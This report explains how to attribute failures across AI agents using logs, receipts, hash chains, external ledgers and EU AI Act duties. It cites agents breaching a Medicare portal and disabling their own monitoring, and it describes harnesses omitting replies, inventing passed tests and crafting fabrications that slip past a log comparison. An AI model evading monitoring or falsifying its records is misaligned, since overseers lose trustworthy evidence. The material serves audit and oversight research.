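A complete trace wouldn't fully replace a record of delegation. A delegation record links actions to the authority behind them, not to the operations that started them, so it can divide the same events differently:

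| Event | Traces | Delegations |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is offline, so the payment firm retries Ana's refund in a new run the next morning | 2 | 1 |
| The payment firm sends refunds for ten retailers to the bank in one batch | 1 | 10 |

If Ana's retailer asked for every action taken under its authority, a search by trace would miss half of the first case, and in the second case it would also return nine other retailers' refunds.

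Mishra and Sharad propose recording traces and delegations separately. A gateway between the agents and their tools gives each delegation an identifier and adds it to every action taken under that delegation. When an agent passes on part of its task, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link to the delegation it came from. The gateway marks an action as "unknown" if the identifier is missing, so investigators don't mistake a gap in the records for an action that nobody delegated.

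In Mishra and Sharad's simulations, the median delegation spanned 35 disconnected pieces of trace in one workflow, 55 in another and one in the third. They chose the settings as a stress test, so these figures show how far traces and delegations can diverge, not how far they usually do. Their gateway records only the calls that pass through it. For the refund run, the retailer and the payment firm would each need a gateway, and each would have to accept the other's identifiers.

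### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In a breach like this, the two sides normally hold different evidence. The portal's logs can show which requests arrived and what data left. The company that ran the agent has the records of its prompts and tool calls, which might explain why the agent sent those requests. A shared identifier could connect the two sets of records, but only once both sides know there is something to look for.

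Delay can also destroy evidence. At least two months passed between the breach and the notification, so any log with a 30-day retention period would have expired before the government could ask for it. The dates alone don't show when OpenAI discovered the breach.

### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues made an early case for agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier lets the other party know which agent it is dealing with and can help it find out who is responsible for that agent.

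More recent proposals put this information into access tokens, the signed credentials that software presents when it calls a service. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft standard, defines fields for the agent, its task, its capabilities, human oversight and the chain of delegation. In the refund run, it could work like this:

1. A server that the payment firm trusts issues a token naming the retailer's orchestrator and its task.
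2. The orchestrator presents the token with the payment instruction.
3. The payment firm checks the signature and stores the identifiers with its record of the transfer.
4. If the payment firm's agent calls the bank, it presents a new token that lists both agents.

The bank could then trace the request back to the retailer without relying on an unsigned message. But it would have to trust whoever issued the tokens, and a stolen token could still name the wrong agent. The tokens also identify who acted without showing whether they acted correctly, so every token in the refund run could be valid even though R was stale.

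The draft includes a reference implementation, which can help developers check the format but doesn't measure whether investigators find causes more often. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Yuan, 2025), a draft that has since expired, proposed a way to carry the call chain specifically in A2A.

### A shared evidence envelope

Identifiers leave open what each company did and what evidence it has. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose collecting this information in a "trust-evidence envelope", a shared file about one delegated action. They would use it when three conditions hold:

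- The evidence or authority behind a claim comes from more than one organization.
- Someone must rely on the claim without letting the party that made it control all the evidence.
- People must still be able to check the claim after a failure, a dispute or the withdrawal of permission.

The refund run meets all three. Applied to it, the proposal would involve these steps:

1. The companies create a manifest that names the action, the parties and the purpose of the evidence. Nobody can edit it afterwards, and a correction requires a new version that links to the old one.
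2. Each company adds signed statements about its own part. The retailer describes the orchestrator's authority and the instruction it sent, and the payment firm describes how it resolved R.
3. Sensitive evidence stays with its owner. The envelope contains a reference to it and, where available, a hash, a short code computed from the data that would almost certainly change if the data did.
4. Anyone relying on the envelope checks the signatures, the delegated authority, the links between events and any declared gaps.
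5. Later corrections and objections go in as new statements, so neither company can erase the other's account.

Under another of Li and Xia's rules, the person checking the envelope must establish whether each credential or piece of evidence was valid at the time of the action, not just whether it is valid now. If the same rule applied to the reference, the payment firm would have to show who held R on the day of the refund. An investigator needs that information to choose between the two runs in the opening table.

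A signed statement can still be false or incomplete. Li and Xia warn that a compromised system could sign a record of an invented event or leave out an inconvenient one. The retailer would therefore want evidence from someone other than the payment firm, such as the bank's record of the account holder. If the companies' statements conflict, the envelope preserves both but doesn't show which is correct.

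Li and Xia have not built a prototype of their proposal, and their three scenarios are worked examples, not experiments. They propose tests for missing, altered and conflicting evidence, which would be a good start. Another useful test would be whether investigators find the origins of failures more often with an envelope than with two ordinary logs.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The Sello protocol is simpler in one respect, because the company that receives a request writes the record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, designed it so that an agent's owner doesn't have to trust the agent or the company running it. In the refund run, the retailer would use it as follows:

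1. The retailer creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and gets a signed access token for the orchestrator that contains the public key.
2. The orchestrator presents the token with the payment instruction.
3. The payment firm checks the token, handles the instruction and writes a receipt. This contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
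4. The firm encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log. Independent witnesses sign the log's state, which makes later changes detectable.
5. The retailer searches the log using a hash of the token, then checks and decrypts the receipts it finds.

Neither the orchestrator nor anyone who controlled the retailer's systems could forge the receipt without the payment firm's signing key. Someone who stole that key could backdate the time inside a receipt, so Sello would use the public log's timestamp to decide which receipts to reject.

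The receipt would settle a dispute about what the retailer sent. If the payment firm claimed to have received a different reference, the retailer could hash its own copy of the instruction and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. But the basic receipt wouldn't show where the failure began. It contains a hash of the output, which was only "success" and didn't include the account number. The payment firm would have to add the account or its holder to the receipt's optional fields.

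Sello also assumes that at least one of the services involved is honest. In the refund run, the payment firm provides evidence about a mistake it may have caused. If its outdated table was at fault, it could sign a false account of the lookup. A second receipt from the bank would help, unless the two firms were colluding.

#### How far Sello has been tested

Figuera's tests measured speed on a laptop with a simulated log. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. These times don't include sending the receipt to a real public log, though a service could do this after replying to the agent. Each signed receipt took up 467 bytes, so a month of the retailer's refunds would need about 14 MB, far less than full traces.

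There is no evidence yet from real use, as Figuera says that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they had little reason to. The tests also don't show how well the protocol handles missing receipts. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A log that holds 20 matching receipts could also return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. The first version of Sello doesn't guarantee complete results. Figuera suggests searching several independent logs, downloading a whole log or requiring logs to sign a statement that their results are complete.

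### Would companies share their records?

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that companies won't share their traces, which can contain customers' details, security information and prompts that competitors would like to copy. The company at fault also has the least reason to cooperate, and a trace header doesn't change these incentives.

Selective disclosure, which means revealing only the parts of a record that someone needs, deals with much of the confidentiality problem. To choose between the two runs in the opening table, an investigator needs only two answers from the payment firm:

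- Did the money go to an account in Ana's name?
- Who was supposed to receive payments sent to R that day, Ana or someone else?

The firm could answer without revealing Ben's name, its agent's prompts or any other payment.

But a firm could choose its answers to protect itself. If its table was out of date, it might claim that R had passed to someone else in March. Li and Xia would require it to declare what it had left out, but a dishonest firm could lie. A better safeguard would be for the firm to hash every change to the table together with a random number, so that outsiders can't guess the contents, and deposit the hash with an outside log when the change happens. The firm couldn't then invent a March change after the complaint, because the log would have no matching hash from March. It could still have recorded something false in March, but it would have had to do so before it knew about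 the dispute.

Before anything goes wrong, the retailer can also use its contract with the payment firm to specify which fields the firm must keep, for how long, and how quickly it must answer questions about a disputed payment. Figuera suggests that payment systems could settle only with services that issue receipts, which would give those services a direct reason to adopt Sello. If cooperation fails, a court may be able to order disclosure, but only of records that still exist.

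A second objection is that receipts in a public log reveal business relationships. Encryption hides a receipt's contents, but Figuera acknowledges that Sello leaves the signing service, the hash of the token and the log's address visible. An outsider could count the payment firm's receipts and group those that came from the same token. The receipts wouldn't name the retailer, but a competitor might guess its identity from the timing and number of payments.

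Using a new token for each refund would prevent this grouping, but the retailer would have to keep every token or its hash to find the receipts later. Figuera also suggests private information retrieval, a technique for searching a database without revealing the query to its operator. This would hide what the retailer was looking for, but anyone who downloaded the whole log could still read the visible fields. With either method, the payment firm's total number of receipts would remain public. Two companies could hide even this by exchanging signed receipts privately, but without the public log they would need another way to show that neither had later changed or replaced a receipt.

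## Whether the record is complete and who wrote it

A signed receipt or log can show who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. An investigator also needs to know whether anything is missing and whether the entries are true, and a signature can't answer either question. The retailer's log of the refund run could lack any of these four properties:

| Property | Meaning | How the refund log could lack it |
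|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The named writer produced the entries | An intruder adds an entry in the harness's name |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the writer stored them | An employee edits step 4 after the complaint |
| Completeness | Every event that the log is supposed to cover has an entry | The harness never logs the lookup agent's reply |
| Truth | The entries match what happened | The harness logs the right reference, though the lookup agent returned the stale one |

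In the last two cases, the harness signs its own log and nobody edits it later, so the log is authentic and intact. The false entry would make the original refund run look like run B, in which the orchestrator took the stale reference from an old order. The log would still pass every signature check, and an investigator who relied on it would blame the wrong agent.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

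A hash chain makes later edits visible by storing each entry's hash in the next entry. Here is a three-entry log, with invented hashes shortened to three characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup agent returns the stale reference | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | Orchestrator instructs payment to that reference | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Transfer tool returns "success" | e40 | 2b9 |

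The harness computes each hash from the entry's text and the previous hash. If an employee changes entry 1 to show the right reference, its hash changes, say to f03, and no longer matches the 7c1 in entry 2. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries causes a similar mismatch.

But the employee could recompute all three hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The altered chain would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, 2b9, would notice the change. Deleting entry 3 would be even easier, because the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

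The harness signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits the log and recomputes the hashes can't sign the new ones without the private key. The retailer has the key, so it can still rewrite its own log and sign the new hashes.

A checkpoint deals with that problem by having the harness send its latest hash to a party the retailer doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or a public log. Once that party holds 2b9, the retailer can't change entries 1 to 3 without creating a mismatch. Checkpoints also expose a fork, in which the retailer shows different people different versions of its log, because only one version can match the checkpointed hash.

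| Change | Hash chain alone | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder without the key edits an old entry | Detected unless the intruder recomputes the later hashes | Detected | Detected |
| The key's owner rewrites an old entry and recomputes the chain | Missed | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers the entry |
| Someone deletes the newest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers them |
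| The harness never writes an entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness writes a false entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with checkpoints on a public blockchain. The system groups events into batches and hashes each batch as a Merkle tree, hashing the events in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash remains. It publishes only a hash derived from that final hash. To prove later that an event belonged to a batch of 100, the operator needs about seven hashes and none of the other 99 events.

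The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in tests on synthetic runs and raised no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and checkpoints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. But Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. They also warn that new entries may be false after an attacker takes over the machine.

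Most companies probably don't have even these protections. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026, *NovaFabric*) checked the documentation of eleven observability tools, including LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix and Opik, and found that none made stored traces tamper-evident. NovaFabric adds signatures, trusted timestamps and an append-only log. In tests, it recorded every expected model call and Model Context Protocol tool call, but its records covered only about 65% of what the test scenarios were supposed to capture. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

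### What Hearsay found

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the cases in the last two rows of the table directly in *HEARSAY*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made its harness falsify the log in 28 runs. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

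They also looked for stronger protection in sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the harness computed.

This audit relied on language models reading source code. One model read each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. Neither it nor a model from another vendor found a second writer. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit covers the frameworks as published, so it doesn't account for a gateway with its own log that a company might add.

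#### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

Records can also lose events without anyone tampering with them. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also saves neither when it rejects a call for containing an argument it doesn't accept.

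Dai and colleagues ran unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the 28 saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. Overall, 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejected, and 2 had no clear explanation.

A gap like this could easily lead to a wrong attribution. Suppose the payment firm's harness worked the same way, and the payment agent's model produced one reply with two tool calls, one to check the account holder's name and one to transfer the money. If the harness rejected that reply and the model then called only the transfer, the saved record would show no attempt to check the name. The investigator would blame the model, with no sign that the harness had rejected the check.

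Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) were misleading, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record showed whether it was misleading.

#### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues then tested how much a reader can learn from a harness's record. They had five coding harnesses try to fix fourteen software bugs, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agents' model. Three models then read the records, along with the output of the failing test and the final code changes. Claude Sonnet 5 named the bug in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, no model exceeded 17%. These scores are for naming the bug the agent was trying to fix, so they aren't comparable with scores for finding an agent's decisive step.

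The same readers were much worse at judging whether the record was reliable. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and changed one item in each copy, by removing a message, rewriting one or adding one that was never sent.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

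Gemini's 85% overstates how well it detects alterations, because it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. That is a difference of 43 points, about the same as Claude's 44. Dai and colleagues had revised the alterations until a strong model could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions, so cruder changes would probably be easier to notice.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as doubtful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models did better on the invented claim about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented claim every time as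 the agent's own report.

The models also overstated the strength of their evidence. They had to label each passage they cited as either the agent's own words or something that could corroborate them, such as a tool's output. The share they labeled as corroborating was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check supported. Investigators therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own assessment of how well its attribution is supported.

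#### A ledger outside the harness

Hearsay's remedy is a second record of the same events, kept by a party outside the harness's control. A proxy logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and other software logged each process that started and each file that changed. A program then compared the two records, classing entries missing from the harness's record as omissions and entries found only there as inventions or rewrites.

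The best test is the one on 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, because Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before those runs. They altered copies of 66 records, and the comparison exposed 64 of the alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions.

The comparison raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. Comparing 199 unaltered records with the ledgers of different runs produced a warning every time, so the rules were not too lax to flag anything.

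An earlier test shows why the rules should be set first. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions Dai and colleagues had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's final tool output, which the harness never sends back to the model. Adding exemptions after reading the records reduced the false alarms to one.

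The ledger made it possible to check the records, but it did not make faults easier to find. On the first 140 runs, giving readers the ledger changed how often they named the software fault by at most about two percentage points. A second writer may therefore be of little use to a company that already trusts its harness, but very useful to one that has to convince an outsider.

### Why an omission leaves a signed log valid

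Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a company's own log can never establish that every action followed a policy, however well the company protects the log. The proof uses a simple model:

- The audited company writes and signs its own records. It may leave out an action but never invents one.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited company can't change their records.
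- An auditor's rule gives one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never says "supported" about a false claim or "contradicted" about a true one.

The central lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them. This applies the earlier argument about runs A and B to a claim about many actions.

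Suppose the retailer claims that a manager approved every payment its agents made in March:

1. In one possible March, the agents made 900 payments, a manager approved all of them, and the signed log lists them all.
2. In another, the agents made the same 900 payments and one more without approval, which the harness never logged.
3. The log is identical in both cases. The missing payment changes no entry, hash or signature, and no checkpoint of those entries.
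4. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, so an auditor who reads only this log can't soundly call it supported in either.

The bank's records would settle the question, because they would list 901 payments. The claim is easier to contradict than to support, since one unapproved payment is enough to contradict it. But if a payment appears to have no approval, the auditor also needs to know that the approval log is complete, because the payment may have been approved and the record lost.

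The assumption that the company never invents an action is generous, since aider's records contain false claims. It strengthens the negative result, because even a company that only omits actions can't prove from its own log that the log is complete. But a real auditor would have to rule out invented entries before treating any entry as proof of a violation, so the positive result is weaker.

#### The external emails

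Zhao and colleagues apply the model to a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its document agent sends. They first make the claim specific enough to check: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had given prior approval that named the recipient and the attachment. The agent, an authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

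| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three logs agree | This email followed the policy |
| For another, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | The claim about March is false |
| For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
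| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The confirmation in the third row doesn't count because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy required approval through the server. In the last row, nothing in the signed log indicates a fourth email. The gateway's separate record shows that the email was sent, but not who sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

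### Making gaps visible

An investigator can find the fourth email only by comparing two logs. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which some omissions would show up in a single log. Separate recorders called witnesses observe five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations. Each witness numbers the events on its channel in order, adds them to a hash chain and regularly publishes a checkpoint.

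Suppose the witness for messages between agents numbers the lookup request 41, the reply 42 and the payment instruction 43. If someone later removes the reply, the log jumps from 41 to 43, so an investigator would know that a message was missing, but not what it contained.

Numbering doesn't help if an event never reaches the witness. If someone removes the newest entry, the gap appears only when the next entry arrives. A dishonest witness is a harder problem because it could leave an event unnumbered. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that nobody can counter such a witness from within one organization, and that investigators have to look for inconsistencies with other organizations' records.

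HANSARD would also limit what investigators may conclude from each level of evidence. With a complete record from one witness, they could describe what happened and recommend repairs. To claim a cause, they would also need evidence from re-running the system, and to name a responsible party, they would need independent witnesses at different organizations. The retailer could therefore use its own record to repair its lookup agent, but not to blame the payment firm. Nobody has built HANSARD, so its cost and accuracy are unknown.

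#### PeerReview

Similar ideas are much older than AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system for computers whose owners don't trust one another. In the refund run, it would work like this at step 5:

1. The retailer logs the payment instruction and sends it with a signed hash that covers its log so far.
2. The payment firm checks the signature, logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log.
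3. Each company now has proof that the other logged the message. If the retailer deletes its entry, its log no longer matches the hash that the payment firm holds.
4. Both companies pass these hashes to witnesses, which ask for the log entries between them. A company that keeps one log for the retailer and another for the bank can't produce a single chain that fits both sets of hashes.

Unlike a receipt that only the receiving company writes, this exchange commits both sides.

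PeerReview's witnesses also replay each log on a reference copy of the software and look for differences. This requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and a hosted language model usually doesn't. But Haeberlen and colleagues note that other ways of finding faults could replace the replay. Companies could therefore use PeerReview's record-keeping for agents and leave the search for the cause to investigators.

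A matching log can still contain false information from outside. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The stale reference raises the same problem, because the lookup agent accurately reported what its memory contained.

#### Messages that list their sources

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) adds a different safeguard by having each signed message list the earlier messages it acts on. If the payment instruction lists the lookup agent's reply and that reply has disappeared, the software marks the reply as missing and gives each party a range of possible responsibility instead of one figure. Deleting evidence can widen the range, but it can't raise the minimum for a party whose own messages all pass the checks. The method assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and Du and Chen acknowledge that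 no audit of the record can detect any other influence.

### Limits of a second writer

#### Bypassing it

A gateway's log is complete only if every relevant action has to pass through the gateway. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues let the harness reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also denied the harness permission to write to the proxy's part of the ledger. Restricting the network this way would be harder for a company whose agent has to reach many websites and services.

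An agent may also be able to interfere with systems its owner considers separate from it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A dishonest harness could instead try to write false entries that pass the comparison. Dai and colleagues gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger and had it attempt 100 fabrications. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine passage from the record, and the original rules accepted them all. A one-line fix to the rules after the first 50 attempts stopped all 50 in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

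#### Collusion

If the retailer runs both the harness and the gateway, it can alter both logs. The gateway would still catch accidental gaps like SWE-agent's, but the payment firm would have little reason to trust the gateway's log in a dispute.

The model's provider can supply a third copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. But when they later tested two more harnesses, which received the model's replies in a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider could also have an interest in the outcome if its model may have caused the failure.

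Similarly, PeerReview can miss faults if a computer and all its witnesses are dishonest. Adding witnesses makes this less likely but increases overhead.

#### Cost

The ledger in Hearsay needed about 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but the version Dai and colleagues stored took up 2.78 times as much. If the retailer had 138 GB of traces a month and the same ratios applied, its ledger would add 149 to 384 GB a month. Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for each record format, which took 15 to 26 lines of code in Hearsay.

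PeerReview's continuous auditing added more overhead. With five witnesses per computer, it increased the average network traffic of an email system from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. With two witnesses, a file server could handle only about a third as many requests, although postponing the audits to quiet periods avoided most of this loss.

A second full copy of customers' messages is also a privacy risk. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record hold only the fields needed to check the auditor's rule. For the retailer's payments, these might be the amount, the recipient, the time and the approval. An auditor could use a record this small to confirm that every payment had approval, but not to tell whether the lookup agent or the orchestrator introduced the stale reference.

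#### Events that it cannot see

A second logging program records only what passes through it. Dai and colleagues showed this by making a harness change failing test results to passing ones before the model received them. The false results entered both the harness's record and the proxy's log of model traffic, so the two records matched. The software that logged processes had also stored each test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. Checking the exit codes revealed the false results in all 11 runs where the harness had changed them and raised no false alarms in the 14 runs where it had not.

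The agents had fixed the software in most of these runs despite the false results. In the two runs where the software was still broken, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognized this from the harness's record alone. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault. A second writer can therefore mislead a reader who trusts everything in its log.

The retailer's gateway would have the same blind spot in the refund run, because the transfer takes place at the bank.

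## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies to log what high-risk AI systems do and to keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't list the events that an agent must log, and the rules don't cover many agents, probably including those in the refund run. The logging duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

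### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. A system's status depends on what it is for, not on how independently it acts.

One route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and public benefits), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers agents that rank job applicants. Some systems in these areas are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk, but the provider must document its assessment of the risk before selling the system or putting it into service.

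The other route covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

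A coding agent or general office assistant is therefore usually not high-risk, even if it can delete a database. But its status can change with its use. Under the Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a retailer that set a general-purpose agent to score customers' creditworthiness would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's logging duties.

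The amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. The code affects which body may assess an agent, not whether the agent is high-risk. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers, which include logging.

### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 applies to the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

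- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk, mainly to health, safety or fundamental rights, or to a substantial modification of the system
- helping the provider monitor the system after it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

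This list would help an investigator check a false match, since the log contains the image and names the database. It would be less useful for a missed match, because the minimum covers only inputs that led to a match. Naming the database also doesn't preserve its contents, so if someone had replaced a mislabelled photograph since the search, the investigator would have the same problem as with a corrected memory entry.

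### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

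Some tracing products keep data for much less than six months by default, so a company using one for a high-risk system would have to change the product's settings or store copies elsewhere.

Each duty covers only logs under that party's control. When the provider and deployer are different companies, the place where the system runs largely decides who has to keep what:

| Arrangement | Who keeps the logs |
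|---|---|
| The provider runs the system as an online service | Mostly the provider, and the deployer for any logs it can export or store |
| The deployer runs the provider's software on its own servers | Mostly the deployer |
| The provider hosts the model calls and the deployer hosts the tools | Each keeps its own part |
| A supplier outside both companies runs a tool | Possibly neither, if the supplier's logs are not under their control |

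The second arrangement is awkward for investigations because the provider knows how the software works and has to investigate serious incidents, but the deployer has the logs. Article 26 requires the deployer to inform the provider about risks and incidents but does not expressly require it to hand over its logs, so the provider would benefit from a contract that does.

The last arrangement leaves the largest gap. The Act partly addresses it by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, tool or service used in that system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

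### Access for the authorities

Under Article 21, an authority can obtain the logs from a provider through a reasoned request, again only if they are under the provider's control. Article 21 doesn't mention deployers, but they must cooperate with the authorities, and Article 74 extends the general powers of market surveillance to every operator the Act covers. An authority could therefore probably get a deployer's logs too.

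Authorities also have full access to the provider's documentation and the data sets used to develop the system, where they need these for their work. They can access source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient.

These powers belong to public authorities, so in the refund run they wouldn't entitle the customer to see the retailer's log, or the retailer to see the payment firm's.

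### Investigating serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition, which covers four kinds of outcome:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
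- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 of the Act also sets deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If some facts aren't available in time, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

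A link between the incident and the AI system as a whole triggers a report. A provider can establish this link without knowing which agent or step was responsible, so a log that is useless for attributing the failure could still be enough for the first report.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suppose the retailer's engineers investigated an incident by correcting a stale memory entry and rerunning the lookup. They would have to tell the authorities first if memory counts as part of the AI system. The rule is sensible because the correction could destroy the best evidence of what the lookup agent received.

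A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission published a draft and a reporting template for consultation on 26 September. The draft (European Commission, 2025) doesn't cover the separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, so it could exclude an incident with a general-purpose agent even when the harm is serious.

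### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. It didn't rewrite Articles 12, 19, 26(6) or 73, but it moved the start of the first three:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendments didn't postpone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect on agents until December 2027.

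Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies regularly replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions and add tools, but the amendments don't specify which of these changes would end the exemption. Until its design changes significantly, an agent launched in November 2027 could lawfully run without the logs that an identical agent launched a month later would need.

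Some other amendments affect logging indirectly:

- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including Articles 12 and 19. It can't limit Article 26 this way, but a deployer can keep only the logs that the system generates.
- Machinery leaves the Act's ordinary high-risk rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 12, 19 and 73, but the list doesn't include Article 26.
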